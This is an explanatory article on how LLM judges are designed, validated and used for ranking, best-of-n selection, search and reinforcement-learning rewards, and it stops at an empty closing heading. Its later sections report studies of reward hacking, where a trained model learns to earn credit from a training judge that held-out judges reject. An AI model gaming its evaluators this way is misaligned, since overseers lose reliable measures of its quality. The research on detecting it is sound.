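# Designing an LLM judge: access to the model, absolute or relative scoring, and use before or after generation

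## What an LLM judge is and which choices its builder makes

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that evaluates text, usually another language model's output. LLMs are programs that learn from very large bodies of text to predict what comes next, and a model that can answer a question can also grade someone else's answer. Developers use LLM judges to compare models, monitor products in service, label data and choose the best of several drafts.

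LLM judges are an alternative to two older methods, human grading and automatic metrics. Human graders understand what they read, but they are slow and expensive. Automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words and phrases that a text shares with a reference text. They cost almost nothing, but they give little credit to a good answer in different words. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes LLM judges as an attempt to combine the scale of such metrics with the context-sensitive reasoning of experts. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) cites a 2023 finding by Zheng and colleagues that a judge built on OpenAI's GPT-4 matched the agreement among human raters on writing and role-play. The judge did less well on mathematics and reasoning, where it made verifiable errors.

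The use of LLM judges has since grown faster than the practice of checking them against human judgments. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,334 papers on text generation from four conferences. Before 2023, fewer than 1% of the papers used an LLM judge. In 2025, 46% used one and 43% used human evaluation. Across the whole period, 679 papers used an LLM judge, but only 254 of them compared its verdicts with human ones.

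### The judge as a function

Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, define an LLM judge as a function:

R = P_θ(X_n, C)

Here X_n is a set of n candidates, the texts the judge evaluates. C is the evaluation context: the instructions, the rubric (the written criteria and scale) and any worked examples. P_θ is the language model, with weights θ fixed by training. R is the result, which may be a score, label, preference or ranking, with or without a written explanation.

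There are three kinds of judging, depending on the number of candidates. With one candidate, the judge gives an absolute score or label (pointwise scoring). With two, it picks the better one or declares a tie (pairwise scoring), and with three or more, it ranks them (listwise scoring). *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) treats the form of the output separately, since a judge given several candidates can score each one, rank them or select the best.

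Under this definition, a model's name alone does not identify a judge. *Dear Algo* (2026), a paper on a search and recommendation system, treats the judge as a measuring instrument made up of the model version, prompt, rubric, scale, decoding rule and threshold, and any validation applies to that whole combination. If a builder changes the scale, the result is a new instrument, and the old agreement figures may no longer apply.

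### Two prompts for one question

A pointwise prompt can be very short:

```
Question: Why is the sky blue?
Answer: Air scatters blue light more than red light.

Rate the correctness of the answer from 1 (wrong)
to 5 (fully correct). Reply with one number only.
```

The pairwise version puts a second answer beside the first and asks for a choice:

```
Question: Why is the sky blue?
Answer A: Air scatters blue light more than red light.
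Answer B: The sky reflects the colour of the sea.
```

Which answer is more correct? Reply with A, B or TIE.
```

The builder also decides whether the judge may declare a tie. Gu and colleagues describe prompts that force a choice between two answers, prompts that allow a tie, and prompts that distinguish a tie between two good answers from a tie between two bad ones. Pointwise prompts also vary. Under a template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the judge writes a step-by-step analysis and then gives a whole number from 1 to 10 covering helpfulness, accuracy and clarity together. This single score is easy to store but hard to interpret, because a clear but wrong answer and a correct but muddled one may both receive a 6.

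### How the model arrives at a verdict

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word, part of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark. Given the prompt, the model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these logits, written z, into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

For the pointwise prompt above, the probabilities might be 0.02 for "1", 0.05 for "2", 0.18 for "3", 0.60 for "4" and 0.15 for "5". A decoding rule picks the token to print. Deterministic decoding takes the most probable one, so the verdict is 4. Random sampling would print 4 in about 60% of runs and 3 in about 18%, which is one reason the same judge can give the same answer different grades.

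Al Masoud and colleagues define the final choice as the permitted verdict with the highest score. But the model's most probable token may not be a permitted verdict, since the model may begin with "The answer is" instead of a digit. Builders therefore add a parser, a small piece of code that extracts the grade. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), 17 judges graded news summaries from 1 to 5 under deterministic decoding. The parser took the first valid whole number, and if it found none, the judge ran once more with room for a longer reply.

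If the prompt asks for reasoning before the grade, the model generates that reasoning token by token, computing each token from all the text so far. The probabilities of the grades then depend on the reasoning as well as on the answer being graded. The printed digit does not show how the probabilities were spread, so a 4 with probability 0.60 looks the same as a 4 with probability 0.98.

### Measuring agreement with people

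Most evidence about LLM judges consists of comparisons with human graders, and a few statistics recur.

Accuracy is the share of items on which the judge gives the same label as the human reference. If people and the judge give the same label to 90 of 100 answers, accuracy is 0.90. This measure is weak when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose people accept 90 of 100 answers and a judge accepts all 100. Its accuracy is also 0.90, although it missed all 10 answers that people rejected.

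Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if both graders assigned labels at random but used each label as often as before. For the judge that accepts everything, p_e is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90, and kappa is 0. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 134 studies, cites one in which raw agreement was 0.80 but kappa was only 0.59. By a common convention, kappa values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as "substantial" agreement, but the boundaries are arbitrary.

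Correlation, usually Pearson's r, measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

If people score four answers 2, 3, 4 and 5 and the judge scores them 1, 2, 3 and 4, the correlation r is 1, but kappa is about −0.23 because the judge matched none of the human scores. Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) found in *Judge's Verdict* that the difference between correlation and agreement affects which models qualify as judges. Of 54 models, 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the human consensus, but only 27 of those also agreed with human graders about as much as the graders agreed with one another, or more.

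Rank correlation compares only the order of the scores, not their size. Spearman's ρ is Pearson's r computed on ranks, while Kendall's τ subtracts the share of pairs in the wrong order from the share in the right order. If a judge ranks four answers correctly except for one neighbouring pair, ρ is 0.80 and τ is 0.67. Rank correlation suits a builder who only wants to know which system is better. Mean absolute error is the average distance between the judge's score and the human one, which neither kind of correlation measures. It is 1 for the judge above that scored every answer a point too low. Because correlation leaves out this distance, *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark for legal reasoning in German law, reports all of these types of measure. It also applies kappa to the pass/fail line, because a judge may correlate well overall and still fail the wrong candidates.

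Any measure of how well a judge matches people is only as good as the human labels it uses. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had people rate sentences from 1 to 7 and measured their consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which is related to kappa but allows for many raters. Alpha was 0.86 for sentiment and 0.68 for toxicity, so the toxicity ratings gave a judge a less consistent standard to match. The choice of which human labels to compare the judge with can matter even more. In one study in the healthcare review, the same judge agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases but with the majority of experts in only 51%.

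Agreement figures can also hide errors that consistently favour some answers over others. Position bias is a tendency to prefer a candidate because of where it appears in the prompt. Length bias, or verbosity bias, is a tendency to rate longer answers higher even when they are no more complete or correct. Self-preference bias is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs over equally good ones from other models.

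### Seven choices

Al Masoud and colleagues reduce the design of a judge to seven choices, each between a "dominant" option and an alternative. The numbers in brackets are the papers they list for each option.

| Choice | Common option | Alternative | What is at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black box: the builder sees only the judge's text (11) | White box: the builder also sees logits (1, a mention only) | How much of the judge's uncertainty is visible, and which models are usable |
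| Scoring method | Absolute: each candidate on its own (12) | Relative: candidates against each other (3) | Whether a score means anything by itself, the number of model calls, exposure to position bias |
| Deployment | Cloud (5) | Local (5) | Privacy, running costs, the strength of the available model |
| Subject of evaluation | A model's output (13) | Another judge (1) | Who checks the judge, and where the checking stops |
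| Rubric design | Several criteria combined (8) | A single criterion (2) | Detail of the diagnosis, and how to weigh its parts |
| Knowledge source | The judge's own (11) | Supplied from outside (6) | Whether the judge can recognise a factual error in a specialised field |
| Usage stage | After generation (11) | Before or during generation (2) | Whether the verdict only measures the output or also shapes it |

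White-box access here means access to the model's logits, from which token probabilities can be computed. Other authors use the term for access to the model's internal activations. "Ensembling", the original name for the common rubric option, here means combining several criteria, though elsewhere it often means combining several judges. The alternative to using a judge after generation covers both steering a model while it writes and estimating, before it writes, how much confidence its answer will deserve.

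The table is a useful list of decisions, but its counts are thin evidence for calling an option "dominant" and do not measure general practice. It draws on 13 distinct papers, on subjects such as water treatment, banking, construction schedules, legal consultation and recommender systems. They come from two subsections of a review of 45 papers, which Al Masoud and colleagues selected by searching for LLM judges together with terms such as "security", "privacy", "toxicity" and "reliability". Some papers appear on both sides of a row, and others on neither. The deployment row lists five papers on each side, so neither option dominates even within this small set.

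Among the 134 healthcare studies, 67% used an OpenAI model as a judge and closed models were more common than open ones, which suggests more reliance on the cloud than the five-to-five split does. Only 4.5% gave the judge retrieved documents, whereas 6 of the 13 papers gave it some form of outside knowledge. These categories do not match exactly, because Al Masoud and colleagues also count reference answers as outside knowledge, but the difference is a good reason not to treat the table as a survey of the field.

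Builders also make choices beyond these seven. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) lists 45 questions for them to answer and document, including questions about the model's version and settings, the parts of the prompt and how the final score is computed. The choice of model, which has no row of its own in the table, may matter most. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff varied the model, the prompt and either the rating scale or the amount of reasoning, the model accounted for more of the variation than any other choice.

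The judges were generally good, with average ratings only 0.11 points from the human ones on a scale of 1 to 7. But changing the rating scale alone could shift a judge's average error by up to 0.93 points. On a second task, marking 600 answers right or wrong against a verified solution, average accuracy was 96.5%. That figure is somewhat inflated, because most of the correct labels were set by agreement among at least 90% of the judge designs. Changing the model could also shift leniency, the share of a judge's errors that are wrong answers marked right, by up to 56 percentage points. Judges made only about 20 errors each on average, so this share can vary widely by chance, but two judges with nearly the same accuracy may still differ in whether they mostly accept wrong answers or reject right ones.

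Al Masoud and colleagues call their seven dimensions "independent" and "orthogonal". If they are, a builder can settle each row without looking at the others. The researchers did not test this claim, and it still needs to be checked against working designs.

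## Judging finished answers: reporting quality and picking the best one

Most LLM judges evaluate finished answers. A team may use a judge to report how good a system's answers are on average over many prompts, or for best-of-n selection, which means generating n answers to one prompt and keeping the one the judge rates highest.

To measure average quality, a judge's scores only need to be right on average. If the judge overrates some answers and underrates others at random, the errors largely cancel out over a few thousand prompts. If it overrates every answer by 10 points, the average will be 10 points too high, however many prompts the team adds. That judge would still pick the right answer in best-of-n selection, which depends only on the order of the answers to each prompt. Random errors are more harmful in selection because each prompt is a separate decision, so the errors don't cancel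 out across prompts.

### Reporting an average

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) tested how reliable raw judge averages are. Five systems answered 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. OpenAI's small GPT-4.1-nano judged the answers, and scores from GPT-5, which costs about 16 times as much, stood in for the truth. In 50 repeated runs, the 95% confidence intervals computed from the raw judge scores never contained the average GPT-5 score.

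Their remedy is calibration. The team obtains reference labels for a small random share of the answers and fits a function f that turns a judge score into the label it predicts. The estimate is then:

estimate = average of f(S) over all answers + average of [Y − f(S)] over the labelled answers

Here S is the judge's score and Y is the reference label. If f predicts labels that are 0.03 too high on the labelled answers, the second term lowers the estimate by 0.03. For that term, f is refitted without the answers used to check it. Coverage rose from 0% to about 95% with intervals that also allowed for uncertainty in f. Calibration cut the typical error by 72%.

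A calibration that works for one system may fail for another. The function fitted on one Llama model carried over to three other set-ups but overrated a deliberately unhelpful system by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. Landesberg and Narayan therefore recommend checking the calibration on 50 to 200 labelled answers from each system. Ranking the systems was easier than estimating the quality of each. Even the raw scores put 90.9% of system pairs in the right order, although four of the ten pairs included the deliberately unhelpful system.

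Rankings can still go wrong when a judge favours some systems over others. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested five recent judges on 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons, each with one human vote. Every judge had low agreement with individual votes (median kappa 0.22), perhaps partly because one user's vote is a noisy standard. Even so, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranked the nine systems almost as the voters did, with a Kendall's τ of 0.89, while GPT-6 Luna reached only 0.17.

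Han and Kim also drew repeated samples of 25, 50 and 100 verdicts for each pair of systems, and counted a judge as stable once 95% of samples favoured the system that voters preferred. Haiku and Flash-Lite were stable with 25 verdicts on 22 of 23 pairs. Luna was still not stable with 100 verdicts on 16 of the pairs. On those pairs, its verdicts were either split too evenly or mostly favoured the system voters liked less, in which case larger samples would favour the wrong system more consistently.

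A judge that ranks systems well may not be good at choosing answers. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) ranked judges on both abilities and found that the two rankings differed.

### Picking the best of four

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured best-of-four selection directly on 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. For each prompt, two candidate answers came from the same Llama 3.3 70B setup, one from that model with different standing instructions, and one from a larger Llama model. GPT-5 scored each answer separately from 0 to 100. The answer with the highest score was selected, with ties broken at random.

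Over all the answers, judge scores and reference scores had a correlation of 0.47, which looks respectable. The measure that matters for selection is the share of the possible gain that the judge captures:

captured gain = (Q_judge − Q_random) / (Q_best − Q_random)

Each Q is the average reference score of the answers chosen by the judge, at random, or by a perfect selector. GPT-5 captured 21.0% (95% interval 18.9% to 23.3%). It found the best answer for 31.6% of prompts, compared with roughly 25% for a random pick. About 67% of pairs of answers to the same prompt received identical scores.

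The 21.0% probably measures agreement with a model's scores rather than people's. Landesberg took the reference scores from an earlier data release. Landesberg and Narayan describe what appears to be the same release, with the same source of prompts and the same five sources of answers, including the unhelpful system. They report that GPT-5 produced the reference scores and that GPT-4.1-nano was the judge. It is still not certain which model produced which scores in Landesberg's data.

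### Why a respectable correlation can hide a poor selector

Some prompts get good answers from every system and others get poor ones. If a judge's scores reflect this difference, they will correlate with the reference scores even if the judge cannot tell which answer to a given prompt is better. Suppose two answers to an easy prompt have true qualities 0.90 and 0.80, and the judge scores them 0.90 and 0.95. Two answers to a hard prompt have true qualities 0.30 and 0.20, and the judge scores them 0.30 and 0.35. The correlation over all four answers is 0.97, yet the judge picks the worse answer to both prompts.

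Landesberg separates the two effects by splitting each score into the average for its prompt and the candidate's deviation from that average. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. The within-prompt correlation, computed on the deviations alone, was 0.27. The global correlation combines both parts:

r_global = r_between × √(b_S × b_O) + r_within × √(w_S × w_O)

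Here b and w are the shares of variance between and within prompts, for the judge (S) and the reference (O). The within-prompt term is 0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19), or about 0.06. The remaining 0.41 of the 0.47 comes from agreement about differences between prompts, so a judge with the same variance shares that could not tell which candidate was better would still score 0.41.

*Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (DiIanni and Deutsch, 2025) examined a machine translation scorer that takes only the source sentence as input. The scorer gives every translation of a sentence the same score, so its within-sentence correlation with human ratings is 0. Its global correlation was 0.262, higher than BLEU's 0.149.

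The gap between the global and within-prompt correlations depends on the data. Landesberg found a much smaller gap on 512 mathematics problems with right-or-wrong labels, where 70% of the label variance lay within prompts. The global correlation was 0.38 and the within-prompt correlation was 0.30.

### How much gain a correlation should buy

In an idealised case, the captured gain equals the within-prompt correlation. Assume that judge score S and true quality O are jointly normal within a prompt, with correlation ρ, that the candidates are independent draws, and that no scores tie. Put both on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Then quality can be written as

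O = ρS + √(1 − ρ²) × Z

where Z is noise with mean 0 that is independent of S. The judge picks the candidate with the highest S. Since the choice depends only on S, the noise of the chosen candidate still averages 0, and its expected quality is ρ × m_n. Here m_n is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws: 0.56 for two candidates, 1.03 for four and 1.42 for eight. A perfect selector would obtain m_n and a random one 0. So:

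captured gain = (ρ × m_n − 0) / (m_n − 0) = ρ

The number of candidates cancels out, so the judge captures the same share of the available improvement however many there are. More candidates still bring better answers because m_n grows.

With a within-prompt correlation of 0.27, the formula predicts 27%, but the measured figure was 21.0%. Landesberg attributes the difference to ties, to quality that is not normally distributed and to noise that varies between answers. The normality assumption is not exact. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) plotted the reference scores of 8,192 answers to each of four prompts and found departures from a normal distribution, especially in the tails. The tails matter more as n grows because the best of many candidates comes from them.

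Ties lower the captured gain because the judge has to choose at random among the tied answers. If four answers with qualities 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 all get the same score, the expected quality of the chosen answer is 0.74, compared with 0.90 for the best answer.

Suppose the judge's underlying impression has a correlation of 0.40 with quality, but it prints only "pass" for above-median answers and "fail" for the rest. On the underlying impression, passing answers average 0.80 standard deviations above the mean and failing ones 0.80 below. At least one of four candidates passes in 15 cases out of 16, so the chosen answer averages 0.80 × (15/16 − 1/16) = 0.70, compared with 1.03 if the judge had reported its full impression. The share of the possible gain captured therefore falls from 40% to 0.40 × 0.70 / 1.03, or 27%. The printed labels have a correlation of 0.32 with quality, so using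 that correlation to estimate the share would still overstate it, at 32%.

The number of available scores is only part of the problem. In a simulation by Landesberg with fixed noise, the captured gain was 57.6% on a continuous scale, 54.9% with 20 levels and 40.8% with five. GPT-5 used about 20 different scores, so by this estimate it should have lost little of the gain. Unrelated answers spread evenly over 20 levels would tie only 5% of the time, so the 67% tie rate means answers to the same prompt mostly received the same few scores. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) reports similar clustering of scores in a reinforcement-learning task. One judge gave so many items a 0 or a 9 that half of the pairs tied, compared with 2.7% when it ranked the same items.

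Landesberg repeated the test with five other judges on 500 of the prompts:

| Judge | Global correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Tied pairs | Captured gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 25% | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 60% | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 58% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 55% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 61% | 18.6% |

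For every judge, the captured gain is within about six percentage points of the formula's prediction, so the within-prompt correlation gives a useful first estimate. GPT-5.2's lead may partly reflect its relation to the model behind the reference, if GPT-5 did supply it. Calibration does not help pick the best answer, because a function that only rises with the score leaves the answers in the same order, apart from ties. It improved the global correlation by about 23% on average over the five judges but lowered the captured gain by 0.3 points.

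### Comparing answers directly

If ties between separate scores hide differences the judge can detect, asking it to compare two answers directly should reveal some of them. Landesberg tested both methods on the same 7,000 pairs. With direct comparison, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and the captured gain rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. In 3,662 pairs, the separate scores had tied although the reference preferred one answer. The pairwise judge chose an answer in 97.9% of these and was right 78.5% of the time.

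This is a large improvement, but the test was easier than real selection because it used two candidates instead of four and included 500 control pairs in which one answer was deliberately bad. The captured gain weights each pair by its difference in quality, so these control pairs count for more than their 7% share.

Comparison also did better in a first attempt with four candidates, capturing 51.3% against 20.7% for scoring, but nearly all the prompts lacked some of the six possible comparisons. When Landesberg ran all six for every prompt, scoring won. GPT-4.1-mini captured 26.2% by scoring and 12.3% by comparing on 100 prompts, and GPT-5 captured 79.8% and 68.6% on 40 prompts. Comparing also used more than twice as many tokens. These samples are small, and Landesberg does not explain why GPT-5's scores captured 79.8% here but 21.0% in the main test. Given these results and the doubt about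 which model produced the main scores, the rise from 21.1% to 61.2% is weak evidence that pairwise judging would help as much elsewhere.

In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, Guan and Du (2026) found that the question put to the judge also matters. They used knockout tournaments to choose among eight answers to mathematics, exam and chess problems. When the judge compared answers using five prompts, each on a different aspect such as logical soundness, the tournament beat separate yes/no approvals on the same aspects in all 15 combinations of answering model and task. When the judge was instead asked five times which solution was better overall, the tournament did worse than the approvals in nine of the ten combinations tested. The aspect tournament can need about four times as many input tokens as the approvals.

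### Knowing when a choice is doubtful

A team could send doubtful choices to a person or a stronger model if the judge's confidence reflects how likely it is to be right. On 490 pairs, Landesberg compared the token probabilities of "A" and "B" with stated confidence, the probability the judge gave when asked how likely A was to be better. The average gap between the predicted and actual share of wins for A was 0.12 for stated confidence and 0.27 for token probabilities. When the token probability of A averaged 0.98, A was better in only 61% of cases. When stated confidence averaged 0.69, A was better in 46%. The test divided the pairs into five bands and weighted them equally, though some bands may contain few pairs.

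When the judge scored each answer separately, the margin between the top two answers was almost useless as a warning, because the top score was tied in 99% of 500 sampled prompts. Asking the judge for a 95% interval around each score worked better. When a quarter of the prompts could go to the reference grader, sending those with the widest intervals captured 26% of the improvement of ideal routing over random routing, compared with 5% for the margin. But the intervals were too narrow, containing the reference score only 74% of the time.

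### What to measure before relying on a judge

To report an average, the team needs reference labels on a random sample of answers from each system. The average difference between the labels and the calibrated scores shows whether the judge scores that system too high or too low. The interval around the reported average should include the uncertainty of the calibration. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) proposes judging an automatic metric by how much human labelling it saves in this kind of design, which suits this purpose better than correlation does.

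For selection, the team needs labels for all the candidates of each sampled prompt. It should report the within-prompt correlation, the tie rate, the captured gain and top-1 accuracy. In Landesberg's data, labelling about 490 prompts gave an estimated captured gain of 23.2% (interval 17.3% to 29.1%). Landesberg suggests that selection becomes worthwhile at a within-prompt correlation of about 0.4. This threshold is rough, since the same analysis estimates a 25% gain at a correlation of 0.17, while the main judge had a correlation of 0.27 and captured 21.0%. *Ties Matter* (2023) points out that the correlation is undefined when all the scores in a group tie. In practice, such groups drop out when per-prompt correlations are averaged, so a judge can look better by tying on the hard ones.

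The candidates should come from the generator the team will use. When Landesberg added the deliberately bad answers to the main test, the global correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and the captured gain rose from 21.0% to 67.2%, even though the judge hadn't changed. In a pilot with four fresh answers from a single model, the captured gain was only 2.2%, though the pilot had just 24 prompts.

In *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) also had judges choose among ten answers from one model. One of the ten was the greedy answer, produced by deterministic decoding. It is a stricter baseline than random choice because it tends to be better than a random sample, and it requires only one generation. All ten judges beat random choice, but four did worse than always keeping the greedy answer.

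## Using a judge to guide or anticipate generation

A judge can also affect an answer before the generator has finished or even started it. Al Masoud and colleagues call this a priori use. The term covers several technically very different arrangements. A judge can score partial answers during a search, criticise a draft for the generator to revise, or supply the reward that trains the generator. A system can also predict whether an answer will be reliable, and then answer, abstain or pass the question to another model. Li and colleagues list further uses in choosing tools and routing requests between models.

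Al Masoud and colleagues list only two works under this heading, and neither is typical. *Defining and Evaluating Decision and Composite Risk in Language Models* (Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) uses a small statistical classifier, not a language model, to decide whether a model should answer. *LSRP* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) has a judge score finished answers, then uses the scores to guide later ones. Most of the evidence on using a judge before generation comes from other work.

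### Scoring partial answers during a search

A step-level search brings the judge in earlier than best-of-n selection does, so that the generator can drop a bad start. JETTS, the benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, tests a version called beam search on mathematics and code, and treats each line of an answer as one step:

1. The generator writes ten possible first lines.
2. The judge compares them in pairs and keeps the best five.
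3. The generator writes two continuations of each, which makes ten candidates again.
4. The cycle repeats, to a depth of at most ten steps, and the judge picks the final answer.

JETTS scores each judge by its captured gain, using the greedy answer rather than a random pick as the baseline. A judge whose picks are only as good as the greedy answer therefore scores 0.

The ten judges had between 7 and 70 billion parameters. The best of them scored 0.138, three scored below zero, and random choice scored −0.139. A process reward model, trained specifically to score individual steps, reached 0.195 with only 7 billion parameters. Small judges generally worsened the results of large generators.

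Judges are trained mostly on complete answers, so partial ones may be unlike their training data. Zhou and colleagues tried a "lookahead" version, in which the generator quickly completes each candidate before the judge scores it. This helped seven judges and slightly hurt three on mathematics, while on code it helped five and hurt five. Even with lookahead, judges on mathematics struggled to do better with beam search than by choosing among ten complete answers, which takes far fewer calls.

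### Critique and revision

An LLM judge can explain what is wrong with an answer, whereas many other scoring models output only a number. JETTS also tests whether these explanations help a generator improve its answers. The generator writes one answer, the judge rates and criticises it, and the generator may revise it. After up to nine rounds, the judge picks the best version.

JETTS compares answers revised using a judge's critiques with two simpler alternatives, the greedy answer and the judge's pick from ten independent answers. It divides the performance of the revised answers by that of each alternative and reports the lower ratio. For the six judges that could write critiques, this ratio ranged from 0.94 to just under 1, so revision always did worse than at least one of the alternatives.

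Most generators made few revisions, and the revised answers were usually close to the first draft. Llama 3.1 8B revised the most, but the judge still chose its original answer most often. Zhou and colleagues read more than 100 revisions and found two common faults in the critiques. Some judges gave wrong answers high marks for being easy to follow, so their critiques didn't prompt the generator to correct them. Others criticized minor points of style in correct answers, and the revisions sometimes made those answers wrong. These judges date from 2024, and stronger models may write more useful critiques.

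### Judge scores as a training reward

Search and revision leave the generator itself unchanged. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a reward for each, and has its weights adjusted so that well-rewarded answers become more likely. This works well when a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used a judge to extend the method to medical and scientific questions that no program can easily check. They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters in this loop:

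1. The model writes 16 answers to a prompt.
2. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, scores each answer using a rubric specific to that prompt, and the score becomes a reward between 0 and 1.
3. An algorithm called GRPO compares each reward with the others for the same prompt.
4. The algorithm makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely.

The comparison in step 3 gives each answer an "advantage":

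A_i = (r_i − mean of r) / standard deviation of r

If four answers receive rewards of 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, their advantages are about 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. As in best-of-n selection, only the differences in score between answers to the same prompt matter. If the judge gives all 16 answers the same score, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, training with the best rubric method gave scores up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than training on direct ratings from 1 to 10. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the relative gain was up to 7%. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in training and also graded the HealthBench answers, so part of that gain may come from learning to write answers that this particular judge scores highly. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is better evidence, because marking multiple-choice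 answers rarely needs a judge.

Part of the benefit also came from reference answers. In a separate HealthBench comparison, direct ratings led to a score of 23.9% and rubrics to 35.9%. But another language model had written the rubrics after seeing reference answers. When the judge giving direct ratings saw them too, the score from direct ratings rose to 31.7%, about the same as the 32.0% from rubrics written without reference answers.

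Later work combines judges with automatic checks. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a study that used automatic checks for closed problems and rubric rewards for open questions. The study found that the combination outperformed either method alone.

### How training exploits a judge's errors

Suppose a judge is right about every answer except one worthless kind, to which it gives full marks. On a hard prompt, the model gives a correct answer once in 1,000 attempts and an answer of this worthless kind 1% of the time. The judge is then 99% accurate, but about ten of every eleven answers it rewards are worthless. Training on these rewards makes such answers more common. Once they make up half of the model's output, the judge's accuracy has fallen to 50%, although the judge hasn't changed.

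This is over-optimisation, also known as reward hacking. The model moves towards whatever the judge overrates, so accuracy measured on ordinary answers no longer applies. Best-of-n selection has a milder form of the same weakness, because the generator does not change and the judge can choose only among n of its answers. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) reports 36 training runs, most of which started from models deliberately primed with bad answers. In these runs, a judge's ordinary accuracy did not predict which flaws training would exploit, and exploitation occurred only on hard prompts.

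Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the problem without such priming. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and scientific questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three leading models from different companies, not used in training, graded the same answers with the same rubrics. Every 25 training steps, the researchers counted how many of the criteria that the training judge had started to mark as met were rejected by all three panel models.

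| Measure | Trained with GPT-4o-mini | Trained with GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's agreement with the panel before training | 83% medical, 76% science | 92% in both |
| Newly credited medical criteria that the panel rejected | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Newly credited science criteria that the panel rejected | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| HealthBench score of the medical model | Peaked at 0.293, then fell | Highest at the end, 0.316 |

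With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the training reward kept rising after the panel's scores had levelled off. The HealthBench score peaked at step 200, and by step 450 the model had lost a quarter of that gain.

### Stronger judges, held-out judges and stopping early

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, but both made much the same kinds of error. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, only implied the required point, or covered the right topic without making the right claim.

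The rubric can also be at fault, even when the judge applies it correctly. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics. Without rubrics, the same panel preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Its answers became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. Mahmoud and colleagues treat this imbalance as a likely cause, but did not test it by changing the rubrics.

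Held-out judges, meaning judges that take no part in training, can reveal the problem because the model has not adapted to them. This is expensive, since three leading models have to grade every criterion at each check. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore also looked for a stopping signal in the trained model's own token probabilities. The model writes ten answers to each of 300 prompts with the rubric in view. The researchers then compare how probable the same answers are with and without the rubric:

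gap = average of [log p(answer | prompt) − log p(answer | prompt and rubric)], per token

The gap is normally negative and moves towards zero as the model learns to write without seeing the rubric the way it would if it could see it. In all four main runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's scores was between 0.91 and 0.97, and it peaked within 100 training steps of them. The training judge's own reward didn't show when the panel's scores had peaked, since it was still at or near its highest at the end of every run.

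Stopping at the peak would have kept the medical model trained with GPT-4o-mini at about 0.293 on HealthBench, still below the 0.316 reached with the stronger judge. The signal also depends on the rubric. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the gap kept closing until the end, even though the panel preferred the original model when it judged without rubrics. Early stopping based on this signal would therefore have missed the rubric's faults.

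Mahmoud and colleagues checked the panel against human experts on individual criteria, but they relied on models to assess the effects of training. Fresh human labels on the trained model's answers would test whether the training judge and the panel share blind spots. Each setting also had only one training run, so the exact figures could change in a repeat run. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a more controlled test system, which plants known biases in a judge so that researchers can see how training begins to exploit them. It also introduces an automatic detector.

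### Scoring answers in advance to choose the guidance

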